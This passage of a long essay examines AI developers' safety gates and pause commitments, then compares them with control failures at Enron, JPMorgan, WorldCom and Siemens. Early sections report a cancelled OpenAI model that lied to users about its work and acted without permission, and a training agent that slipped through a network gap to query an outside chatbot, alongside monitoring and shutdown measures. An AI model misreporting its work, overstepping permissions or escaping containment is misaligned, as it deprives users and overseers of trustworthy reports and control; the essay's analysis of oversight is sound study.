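For the gate, the label matters less than who signs the reports and whom the signers work for. The specialists report to the head of safety, which keeps them out of the product teams, as the decider test requires at this level. One drawback of spreading the work is that a model good at both hacking and speeding up research may be more dangerous than either specialist's report suggests. Assessing that combination now falls to the head of safety or to the advisory group, which reviews the reports but doesn't run the tests.

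### A release that did not happen

OpenAI cancelled a model launch on September 28. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was due to appear in ChatGPT and the company's coding product in October. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Jain told the newspaper that it was more often dishonest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and that it more often went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company had confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

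This is the strongest evidence that frontier developers' checks sometimes bind. After researchers raised concerns during internal testing, the company cancelled a planned launch and explained why.

It is harder to say which rule stopped it. The framework's three tracked abilities do not include lying to users or exceeding instructions, although the Safeguards Report for a highly capable system must cover a model that misbehaves on its own. The company explained its decision without giving the threshold or the model's score. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it applied a written standard, which would also bind future managers, or whether its current managers made a sensible decision. Those managers had good reason to avoid another scandal less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face.

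Outside researchers welcomed the decision and had a similar reservation. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it great news but wanted independent oversight of such choices and a way to determine how the company had reached this one. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate peculiar because nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

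The cancellation probably cost OpenAI less than scrapping a new car would cost a carmaker. OpenAI still had the original Astra and expected its future models to be even more capable, so it lost only the sales from one version. The time-inconsistency account predicts that a company will keep its word when delay does it little harm and a broken promise would probably be exposed, and both conditions arguably held that September. A better test of such a commitment would come when a company had no successor model in sight and a rival was about to launch.

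### Staged reviews and safety cases

The second training pause began eight days before the cancellation. On September 20, an agent in training for search tasks found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The timing comes from the 日本時事新聞 report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The monitoring system detected the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began checking it three minutes later, but the work did not stop for two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

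Under a rule OpenAI had announced in August, staff who receive a highest-priority alert are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Unless OpenAI classed this alert as less serious, its staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed. The monitor worked, and the delay came between a person seeing the alert and the decision to stop.

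By November the company could stop a model faster, using a central system called Control Room that can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Control Room acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher has not built a stop function into their own program. If Control Room fails, the output of frontier models in research also stops. Software enforces this stop, which is a proper default in the sense of the five tests.

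Control Room is part of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three stages. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protection | What comes before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers without internet access | Isolation and monitoring | Tests of whether it behaves as intended and whether staff can monitor it |
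| Internal use | Employees' ordinary work, with access to company messages and source code | The model's own behavior, filters and monitoring | Wider safety tests and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders |
| Public release | Customers' work and accounts | The model's own behavior, filters and investigations afterwards | – |

The 2025 framework focused on release, with earlier checks for models that might be very dangerous. The new arrangement adds a gate before staff use, when a model first gets access to the internet and the company's own systems. Neither gate would have caught the July attack, which happened during research, so isolation at that stage matters at least as much. According to 日本時事新聞, the advisory group may examine the decisions at each stage, but it is unclear how often it will.

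OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, also calls for researchers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as an organized argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. OpenAI models the practice on aviation and nuclear power.

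A safety case requires the people who want to continue to show that doing so is safe. This reverses the burden of proof that the intern on the engagement project met at his company, where the people who wanted a change had to show that the product should change. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complex behavior that makes it hard to match the rigor of aircraft engineering. In September, it was still working on a framework for them. A safety case also needs somebody able to reject it. If one team writes the argument, chooses the evidence and accepts the result, there is no independent check.

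Companies also write such documents because legislators now ask for them. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

OpenAI disclosed at least five stoppages in 2026. Three of them (the long-running model and the August and September training pauses) came after something had gone wrong, although the first signs of Astra's abilities also contributed to the August pause. The other two, Astra's slowdown and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, followed test results. OpenAI's gates do sometimes stop things, but in this period its reactions to failures led to at least as many stoppages as its tests did.

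### Outside assessors with limited access

In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, says staff from four organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and how well its models behave as intended. The arrangement includes a secure on-site workspace, a dispute procedure and conflict-of-interest rules.

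Researchers complained that this was much less than Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that OpenAI seemed to let only two of the assessors talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research explained that if an employee not on an approved list contacted its assessors, the assessors would have to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. An employee who wanted to warn an assessor about a manager would therefore have reason to hesitate. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

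Publication raises a similar difficulty. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists time to fix findings before publication among the company's principles for outside assessors. That delay makes sense for a security flaw, which criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding that managers ignored their own policy. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models, then approved which private information METR could disclose.

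The assessors can still find things that nobody at the company would report, and a company that expects outside assessment may keep better records. But the assessors resemble internal auditors without a board's backing, because OpenAI decides whether to release and their access depends on its agreement. An assessor who found that leaders had overruled the advisory group could tell the company or, after a delay, the public.

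### How Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began with the more explicit promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 ranked models by AI Safety Levels, borrowed from the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and set safeguards for each level. The company promised to pause training if its models became more powerful faster than it could build those safeguards. The policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly toward a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

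The second version of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, reorganized it around specific capability thresholds. Anthropic said it wanted a more flexible approach after a year of working with the first version. The new version also extended an exception for emergencies to cover competition between companies, before OpenAI's framework had a similar clause. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, provided it acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

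In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. The gate worked much as written, though it added protections to the launch rather than blocking it. Days earlier, the company had narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, so that it no longer covered theft by the most sophisticated insiders. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, but because the change came days before the standard applied, outsiders could not tell whether the company had learned something or was short of time.

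Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally. It separates what Anthropic will do whatever others do from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and it moves many of the strictest requirements into the second category. Anthropic would still consider a delay if it led the field and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. In place of the old promise, the company committed to regular public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

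Anthropic had several reasons. Its test results were often too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had not produced the rules that it had hoped its policy would encourage. Some safeguards for the highest levels, such as protecting a model from theft by a determined state, were probably beyond any company acting alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors went ahead.

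That August, OpenAI had just paused some of its training. Anthropic, which had begun with the firmer promise to pause, maintained that its safety guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a similar pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios added that both companies were taking measures such as slowing some releases or giving models first to selected partners, but that neither was stopping. The wording of a promise may be a poor guide to what a company does, though two companies are too few to prove it.

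### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that analyzed drone footage, Google published AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose" was to injure people. It removed the list in February 2025. Senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis explained in a blog post that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. The new principles promise human oversight and conformity with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

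A flat ban, such as one on building missiles, has an advantage over a threshold because it can be applied without a benchmark. It also leaves a company less room to reinterpret the rule when it becomes inconvenient, so a company that wants to drop the rule has to delete it publicly. Human Rights Watch responded that the decision showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law.

The table applies the five tests to the three promises. For Anthropic, it uses the 2024 version, which still contained a promise to pause.

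| Test | OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Anthropic's policy, 2024 | Google's weapons pledge, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold, by the company's own estimate | A large measured rise in capability, or six months of accumulated improvements | A product's "principal purpose", as Google understands it |
| Evidence | Warning scores fixed in advance, but no Critical standard | Thresholds in words, with detailed safeguards only for the next level | None needed in clear cases |
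| Decider | OpenAI's leadership | The chief executive and a responsible scaling officer | Google's management |
| Default | No release above a threshold until leaders accept the safeguards | No release, and in some cases no further training, without the safeguards | No work on weapons |
| Record | Advisers' reasoning on file, with a summary for employees who ask | Decisions go to the board and to a trust that appoints some directors | The public text |

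Anthropic's promise had the best trigger of the three because it was tied to the calendar, which left little room for dispute. All three promises are weak on who decides, since in each company someone also responsible for revenue made the final decision or shared in it. Anthropic's board had to approve changes to its policy, which is a real check, but a board that accepts the argument about competition will approve them.

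### Should a company be able to revise its promise?

The companies have a reasonable case for revision. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their first thresholds in 2023, before anyone had seen the models they would apply to. OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion as a catastrophic risk, and the 2025 version dropped it because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. OpenAI also removed its "low" and "medium" levels, which it had not used in its work. A company that could not make such changes would waste effort on the wrong dangers, which is the problem Wijen identifies with uniform standards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compared early policies from three developers, found that they openly allowed for updates as understanding improved.

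A more contentious argument is that a developer that stops alone hands the lead to rivals who may be less careful. Suppose a company's new model has failed a safety test, and the chance of a disaster would be 1% if everybody used that model and 3% if everybody used the rival's.

- If the company releases and gets 60% of users, the risk is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 3% = 1.8%.
- If it holds back and everybody uses the rival's model, the risk is 3%.

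On these numbers the company does more good by releasing a model that failed its test. But if holding back has more than a 40% chance of persuading the rival to wait too, the average risk from waiting falls below 1.8%, and waiting is better. Releasing is also better only if the failed model is safer than the rival's. If both carry a 3% risk, releasing gains nothing, and any chance that the rival would wait too favors waiting. A release may also attract people who would otherwise have used neither model, which adds to the risk.

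The company that wants to launch estimates all of these quantities. Each developer can believe it is more careful than the others, and if they all believe this, they will all release their models.

Critics object mainly to the timing of the changes and to who makes them. The Future of Life Institute found that four leading developers have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. If a company moves a threshold whenever a model comes near it, the threshold stops nothing, however good the reason for each move. Reacting to the cancelled OpenAI release, Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield said that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see. He called for enforceable limits set by governments.

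OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for pacing AI development through joint action by developers and measures by governments. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, OpenAI wants developers to show at agreed thresholds that their safeguards work. It reported that its own pause hurt its competitive position and that a company holding back alone can fall behind. A shared rule would stop companies from using rivals as an excuse for not holding back. But the proposal does not specify the first threshold or how to pass it, and no company can break the rule until those are defined.

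A company could make it harder to avoid a rule by revising it. It could announce any loosening 90 days ahead, keep the old rule for models already in testing, and publish how the next model would have fared under the old rule. Tighter rules could take effect at once. Under these terms, Anthropic's narrower security standard would not have applied to Claude Opus 4. The drawback is that a mistaken rule would stay in force for another three months, and a company might lose customers to a rival because of a threshold it already knew was wrong.

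## What investigations of corporate scandals found

Most of what outsiders know about release decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic comes from the companies themselves. After a large enough corporate scandal, investigators can force a company to hand over approval forms, emails and board minutes, then compare its written controls with what people did. Enron, JPMorgan Chase, WorldCom and Siemens each had a control that should have prevented or exposed the problem, and official inquiries traced what happened to that control.

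### Enron's conditional waiver

Enron, a Texas energy company, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. Its code of conduct barred employees from profiting personally from a business that traded with Enron. The chief executive could allow an exception if he found that it would not harm the company.

In 1999 Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, asked for an exception to the company's conflict-of-interest rules so that he could set up and run LJM1, an investment fund that would do business mainly with Enron. He would know what Enron's assets were worth while his fund bargained with Enron over their price. Chief executive Kenneth Lay approved the exception and asked the board to ratify it. Enron's rules didn't require ratification, but its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had insisted on it. One Andersen accountant had written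 privately that the idea was terrible and meant "conflicts galore".

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), examined the board's decision to let chief financial officer Andrew Fastow run a fund that did business with Enron, which required an exemption from the company's code of conduct. It drew on subpoenaed documents and interviews with 13 directors. The directors received the proposal by fax three days before a one-hour telephone meeting in June 1999, which also covered a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. They skipped the usual review by the board's finance committee. The board approved a second fund that October and a third a year later. The sales document for the second fund came out the day after the vote and named two of Fastow's subordinates as partners, although neither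 had an exemption. One director received a copy in the mail and threw it away unread.

Directors told the subcommittee that the conflict of interest had not troubled them because they had approved safeguards along with it. The table compares those safeguards with what investigators found. Some findings come from Powers (2002), the report of Enron's internal inquiry, led by a law school dean who joined the board for that purpose.

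| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Senior executives sign an approval sheet for each deal | Some deals had no sheet, some sheets lacked signatures, and some deals closed before the paperwork was complete |
| The chief accounting officer and the chief risk officer review each deal | They checked narrow procedural or risk questions, and neither asked whether the deal was fair to Enron |
| Jeffrey Skilling, then Enron's president, approves each deal | He testified that nobody had required him to, and he did not routinely review the deals |
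| The audit committee reviews the deals every year | It did so twice, for 15 to 30 minutes, from a list of one or two pages, and never asked to see an approval sheet |
| The finance committee reviews the deals every quarter | It did so once |
| The compensation committee reviews Fastow's income from the funds | Its chairman asked a staff member for the figures twice, without naming Fastow, and then let the matter drop |

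In at least 13 deals, the people negotiating for each side reported to Fastow, who sometimes pressed them to give his fund better terms. The board learned how much he had earned only after the Wall Street Journal reported in October 2001 that he had made more than $7 million. Two directors then telephoned him, and he admitted to earning $45 million.

Enron's directors said in their defense that Andersen had approved the company's accounts every year and had never objected to a transaction in front of them, although Andersen's own staff were worried. This is a fair defense for the accounting, which was very complicated, but a weaker one for the approval sheets, since these were only a few pages long and the audit committee had eight deals to look at in its first review.

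Enron's rule against conflicts of interest allowed exceptions with approval, and Fastow got one. The board could have refused, and its minutes recorded the decision. But its approval came with conditions, and it left enforcing them to the people who wanted the deals. The Powers Report concluded that the conflict was so fundamental that it overwhelmed the controls, which suggests that even well-run safeguards might not have been enough and that the directors should have refused.

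### JPMorgan's new risk model

JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, made the trades. One of the bank's limits on the office's trading was a cap on value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only about one trading day in 20. When the estimate rises above the limit, traders are supposed to cut their positions or get permission for a higher limit.

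In January 2012 the office went over its limit. It was already developing a new value-at-risk model, which it expected to produce lower figures because it thought the old one overstated risk. The bank's rules required the Model Review Group, a team outside the trading office, to approve any new model before it was used. The trading office pressed the reviewers to hurry.

A task force of JPMorgan managers published its findings a year later. The employee who built the model had never built one of this kind before. Its calculations ran on a series of spreadsheets, and someone had to copy data from one to the next by hand. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, the model's reviewers considered this process "error prone", but the bank never upgraded its technology to automate it. The reviewers had asked for automation and other repairs, but they approved the model at the end of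 January with that work unfinished. The task force found some evidence that they had sped up their review under pressure, and thought they might have become more willing to overlook the flaws.

The Senate subcommittee that had investigated Enron found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the new model cut the office's measured risk from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders held the same positions. The bank's top managers had meanwhile raised the bank-wide limit for a few days because they expected the lower figure, according to JPMorgan's own *CIO Task Force Update* (2012).

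Part of the reduction came from a spreadsheet error. The formula for measuring how much a rate had moved was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which halved the result.

- The correct calculation is 20 ÷ 110, or about 18%.
- The spreadsheet calculated 20 ÷ 220, or about 9%.

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every movement looked half as large as it was. The bank found the error only after it began losing large amounts of money. In May it went back to the old model and restated the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

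It is hard to say how much of the loss came from approving the new model. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012, and the trading went on. Keeping the old model might only have added to the breaches that managers were explaining away. But the January breach of the bank-wide limit had reached the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, who had to approve the higher limit. More breaches of that kind would have kept bringing the trades to the attention of the one person the traders could not ignore.

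This case is the closest precedent for an AI approval gate because the bank had one for models, and most of it was in place. New models triggered a review by people outside the trading office, who found and documented a real weakness. The gate failed because the reviewers approved the model with repairs outstanding. This gave the traders the approval they wanted, with no consequences if they never made the repairs.

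The lender imagined earlier could avoid this by letting conditional approvals expire. If its head of model risk approves a model on condition that the credit team automates a calculation by March 31, the deployment system could cancel the approval number on April 1 unless the work is done. The credit team would then have to finish it or ask the chief executive for a written override.

JPMorgan also used the model to measure risk against another control, the trading limit. By approving the model, the reviewers loosened that limit, though nobody had decided that the bank should take more risk. An AI developer could do the same by replacing a benchmark shortly before a model reaches the threshold that depends on it. The new benchmark might well be better, as the investment office believed its new model was. To guard against this, the developer could run both benchmarks for a while and explain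 any large difference before relying on the lower score.

### The guidance behind the gate

In April 2011, nine months before JPMorgan's reviewers approved the model, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk that described how such a gate should work. They defined model risk as the harm that can follow when people rely on a model that is wrong or misuse one that is right. They asked banks to keep an inventory of models and to have people who had not built a model validate it. Validation meant checking the theory and the data, comparing the model's predictions with later outcomes, and continuing to monitor the model in use.

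The guidance also let reviewers make temporary exceptions when validation was unfinished, but the bank was supposed to set deadlines for the remaining work and limit how staff used the model until then. JPMorgan's reviewers listed repairs, but nobody made the model's use depend on completing them. The regulators' advice was sound, but JPMorgan didn't follow it when the business was in a hurry, even though it had a specialist review team.

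On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 text with the revised guidance, which is not enforceable and leaves out generative and agentic AI. Banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the 2011 text, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The law firm lists three other documents that the agencies withdrew the same day, including a 1997 bulletin on how examiners should inspect credit scoring models.

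The agencies expect the new version of the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance does not cover chatbots, such as one that summarizes loan applications for a bank's loan officers. A footnote quoted in *SR 26-2 lands*, a post by the software vendor Roval AI, leaves such systems to each bank's own risk management. The guidance still applies to other kinds of AI model, as the consulting firm Patomak notes in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, so a large bank that scores loan applicants with a machine-learning model should consult it. The agencies also announced that they would ask for comments on banks' use of AI.

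The change excludes the systems that banks understand least. Supporters can argue that rules written for pricing formulas fit chatbots badly, and that regulators should not claim to know what a good test looks like before they do. Small banks also had reason to complain about the cost. Regulators can still act against unsafe practices, as they did at JPMorgan, but their formal orders there came in January 2013, after the bank had lost the money.

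### WorldCom's internal auditors

At Enron and JPMorgan, people with the power to refuse gave their approval. The people who uncovered the fraud at the telephone company WorldCom had no such power and reported to the man committing it.

WorldCom paid other companies to carry calls over their networks. These "line costs" were ordinary running expenses, but from 2001 WorldCom's accountants recorded part of them as investments in equipment. If a company records a $100 million line cost as an expense, its profit that year falls by $100 million. If it records the cost as an investment and spreads it over ten years, its profit that year falls by only $10 million.

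The finance chief, Scott Sullivan, directed the entries. According to a University of New Mexico teaching case, the accountants who made them had expected to adjust the figures only once, but came under pressure to do so quarter after quarter. One of them, Betty Vinson, felt guilty about an earlier transfer of $828 million and looked for another job while she kept making the entries.

Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003), who joined WorldCom's board after the scandal broke, explain in *Report of Investigation* why the company's auditors missed the fraud for so long. Internal audit, led by Cynthia Cooper, reported to Sullivan in most respects, though Cooper could also go to the audit committee. Her staff mainly looked for savings and inefficiencies in operations and left the financial statements to the outside auditor, again Arthur Andersen. WorldCom's staff repeatedly refused to give Andersen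 access to the computerized general ledger, the master record of every accounting entry, and Andersen did not tell the audit committee. When a finance manager in the international business complained to Andersen about an unsupported entry in his accounts, WorldCom's controller, David Myers, eventually ordered him to stop meeting the auditors.

In the spring of 2002, Cooper's team began an audit of the company's capital spending, which was close to its usual work. The approved budget did not match the amount in the accounts. A finance employee explained the difference as "prepaid capacity", a term the auditors had never heard and he could not define. One of Cooper's staff got into the ledger and found very large, round-number entries that had moved line costs into the investment accounts. The team could find no invoices or other documents to support them.

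On June 11, Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the audit until later in the year. Instead, Cooper's deputy called the chairman of the audit committee the next day. The auditors also took their findings to KPMG, which had just replaced Andersen. When the auditors questioned the accounting managers, the managers conceded that nothing in the accounting rules supported the entries. Sullivan could not justify them to the audit committee either, and the board fired him. According to *Compensation and Governance at WorldCom* (2002), the company announced on June 25 that it had moved $3.1 billion of expenses in 2001 and another $0.8 billion in early 2002. The directors' investigation later found more than $9 billion in false or unsupported entries since 1999.

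The reporting line alone does not explain the delay. A finance chief who directs the auditors' work can keep them away from his own, but Cooper's department still reported to Sullivan when it caught him in June 2002. The difference by then was that the auditors had chosen a subject close to the fraud, obtained the ledger, and had a new outside auditor with no past opinions to defend. BTW Media, a technology news site, also attributes the discovery to direct access to the entries and the auditors' persistence. Statistical studies provide better evidence of how much the reporting line itself matters.

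WorldCom's auditors reviewed the company for years without seeing the record that exposed the fraud, then found the fraud within weeks of opening it. For an AI developer, the equivalent record is the log of which model ran where, and when. An assessor who sees only documents the company selected is in the same position as Andersen, however many interviews the company arranges.

Dick Thornburgh, the examiner in WorldCom's bankruptcy, told the Senate that there had been a broad breakdown of internal controls, corporate governance and individual responsibility (Thornburgh, 2003). The company, renamed MCI, hired a chief executive who had not worked there during the fraud, and a new finance chief, general counsel and director of internal controls.

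### Siemens before and after the raids

Siemens, the German engineering company, had anti-bribery rules, a compliance office and a requirement that two people approve payments. It also made nearly $1.4 billion in illicit payments to win business, according to *Siemens Agrees To Landmark $800 Million Settlement*, the law firm Miller & Chevalier's account of the US case. Another law firm, WilmerHale, reports at least 4,200 payments in *Siemens Agrees to Record-Setting $800 Million in FCPA Penalties*. The FCPA is the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials.

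US authorities described how staff got around the two-person rule. Some managers signed payment approvals on removable sticky notes, so nobody could tell afterwards who had approved them. Employees could collect large amounts of cash from company cash desks, and other payments went out as fees to consultants who did little or no consulting. Under the five tests, the rule specified who decided, but the staff it restrained could remove the record of the decision.

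Siemens's compliance office was small and had the conflicting jobs of preventing bribery and helping to defend the company when prosecutors alleged it. The SEC's complaint describes a warning that reached top management. In November 2003 KPMG, which also audited Siemens, noticed that employees of the telecommunications division had taken about €4.1 million in cash to Nigeria. A company lawyer investigated for a day. Employees told the lawyer that this was not an isolated case, and the lawyer's report warned of possible crimes. The finance chief read the report, but Siemens disciplined nobody, investigated no further, and did not give the report to the audit committee.

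Munich police and prosecutors raided Siemens's offices in November 2006, and the company settled with US authorities two years later. By then it had replaced most of its top management and hired its first chief executive from outside the company. It suspended new consulting contracts, centralized control of its payments and bank accounts, and offered an amnesty to employees below the top ranks who told investigators what they knew. A legal note on Mondaq (2008) reports that Siemens employed more than 500 compliance staff worldwide, used new software to vet business partners, and introduced its compliance program in 162 of its companies at a cost of $150 million.

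In December 2008, the US Department of Justice explained its leniency toward Siemens in the *Department's Sentencing Memorandum*. Siemens paid $800 million in the United States and $1.6 billion in total, including German penalties. The Department charged the parent company only with violations concerning its books and internal controls, not with bribery. A Justice Department official told reporters that bribery had been "standard operating procedures" at the company, but that its cooperation and reforms had weighed in its favor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Siemens to pay fines in criminal probe*. Siemens also had to accept an outside monitor for four years and chose Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister.

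The size of the penalty probably mattered for other companies as well as for Siemens. Before the Siemens case, the largest US penalty under the bribery law had been $44 million, about 3% of what Siemens paid in bribes. With a penalty that small, a company that wins contracts through bribes has little financial reason to give its compliance staff real power, even if it expects to be caught. Krawiec explains cosmetic programs this way, and the old Siemens program fits that explanation well.

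It is harder to tell from the settlement whether the new program worked. A company that only wanted to look reformed would also add staff, handbooks and software, and the prosecutors who praised these measures had a settlement to justify. The central payment controls are better evidence because they removed the means that employees had used, regardless of what those employees thought of the new handbook.

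### Who could refuse, and who could get around it

| Company | Who could refuse | How people got past the control | What forced a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | The chief executive and the board | The board granted an exception and did not enforce its conditions | A newspaper's report on Fastow's income, then bankruptcy |
| JPMorgan | The Model Review Group | The group approved the model before the trading office had made the repairs | Trading losses, press attention and regulators' orders |
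| WorldCom | Nobody in internal audit, which could only report | The finance chief ordered the false entries and supervised the auditors | Internal audit's own discovery, with the audit committee and a new outside auditor |
| Siemens | Nobody in the compliance office, which could only investigate | Managers used cash, consultants and removable signatures | The Munich raids and US prosecutors |

Fastow asked for an exception and got one, and JPMorgan's traders received an approval with a list of required fixes, so nobody at either company had to defy a refusal openly. A log of formal overrides would have recorded little. To be useful, a log for an AI gate would also need to include exceptions, conditional approvals and every condition still open after its deadline, because a determined manager will prefer those routes to an override recorded under his own name.

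WorldCom is the only one of the four companies where an internal check ended the misconduct, and that required someone outside management to act on the findings. Cooper's evidence would have gone to Sullivan if the audit committee's chairman had not taken her call. At Siemens, the company lawyer's warning stopped with the finance chief. The contrast supports giving checkers direct access to the board, but a comparison of two companies can't show that access decided the outcome, especially since Cooper also had stronger documents and was more persistent.

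JPMorgan's *Form 8-K* (2013), a public filing, reports that the board's risk committee must now agree before the bank hires or fires its chief risk officer, and that the committee will hear more regularly about model approvals and breaches of important limits. The bank was also to add risk specialists to internal audit. The board cut chief executive Jamie Dimon's pay from $23 million for 2011 to $11.5 million for 2012, partly because of the bank's trading losses. The pay cut makes it more expensive for a chief executive to let a business unit have its way, and the committee's new power makes it harder to remove a risk officer who objects.

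### What case evidence leaves out

Investigators examine companies after something has gone wrong, so they don't see the companies that had the same flaws but avoided scandal. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 companies let the finance chief supervise internal audit, and that ten of the 1,000 collapse in accounting scandals. If the reporting line makes no difference, about six of the ten will still have it. Investigators who study those ten will repeatedly find the same weakness and may well recommend abolishing it. To learn whether it matters, they would have to compare the ten with the 990 that didn't collapse, but they don't subpoena those companies.

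Successful controls are missing from these cases for a similar reason. If another bank's reviewers rejected a flawed risk model in 2012, the traders probably fixed it, and no Senate committee held a hearing. These cases therefore can't show that enforced controls are rare.

Investigators also know the outcome, which makes warnings look clearer than they were at the time. KPMG's question about cash for Nigeria stands out now, but auditors raise many questions that turn out to have harmless answers, and the settlement documents don't show how many other questions Siemens's staff were handling that month.

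How far a report can be trusted also depends on who investigated. Powers and the WorldCom directors joined their boards after the events, which gave them some distance, but they worked for the companies they were investigating. JPMorgan's managers reviewed their own bank. Harvey Pitt, a former SEC chairman, told Fortune (2013) that using outside lawyers did not make the review less biased as long as JPMorgan employees directed it, and that the review should have explained how the bank's protective risk models broke down. JPMorgan noted in its filing that regulators might focus on other facts and reach different conclusions. The Senate's separate inquiry and the bank's review differ in places over who was to blame, but they agree about the model's approval, the unfinished repairs and the pressure from the trading office, which is good reason to trust their description of the control.

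JPMorgan's well-documented failure is enough to show that an independent reviewer, a written policy and a signed approval don't guarantee an effective gate, because the bank had all three. The cases also show how people got around controls, such as through open conditions, missing signatures and a ledger that auditors could not see. In the year before its scandal broke, each of the four companies would have answered yes to a survey question about whether it had a policy.

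## Studies of corporate compliance programs

A compliance program is the codes, training, hotlines, audits and specialist staff that a company uses to get its people to follow the law and its own rules. Researchers who study these programs compare many companies at once, whereas the investigators of Enron, JPMorgan, WorldCom and Siemens did not examine companies that had similar weaknesses but avoided a scandal. The most useful studies cover areas where the government collects data on results, such as workplace safety, pollution and hiring.

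### Why companies with programs differ from the start

Companies usually choose whether to adopt a compliance program, and their reasons can bias studies of whether the programs work. Some adopt one because their managers already care about the rules. These companies would have broken fewer rules anyway, so programs look more effective than they are. Others adopt one after a prosecution or a run of accidents, which makes programs look less effective. Size also complicates the comparison between companies with and without programs, because a large company has more lawyers to write a code and more sites where an inspector can find a fault.

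Timing can mislead researchers even when they follow a single company. Suppose a manufacturer averages ten safety violations a year, though the number varies. After a year with 16, its managers introduce an ethics program, and the next year it has ten. The company has only returned to its average, but the program appears to have prevented six violations.

Researchers can adjust for measurable differences between companies, such as size, industry and profits. They can also compare each company with itself over time, which removes any difference that stays constant. That comparison doesn't help if something else changed when the program began, such as the arrival of a stricter chief executive. Assigning programs to companies at random would be the best solution, but none of the studies below could do that.

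### Codes, training and commitment

US sentencing guidelines reduce fines for companies with effective compliance programs, on the assumption that such programs prevent offenses. McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers (2002) tested this assumption by comparing the ethics programs of large US companies with the companies' violations of federal workplace-safety rules, and found no sign that the programs reduced violations. Of the other company characteristics they took into account, only financial performance was linked to violations, with companies whose profits were declining having more of them.

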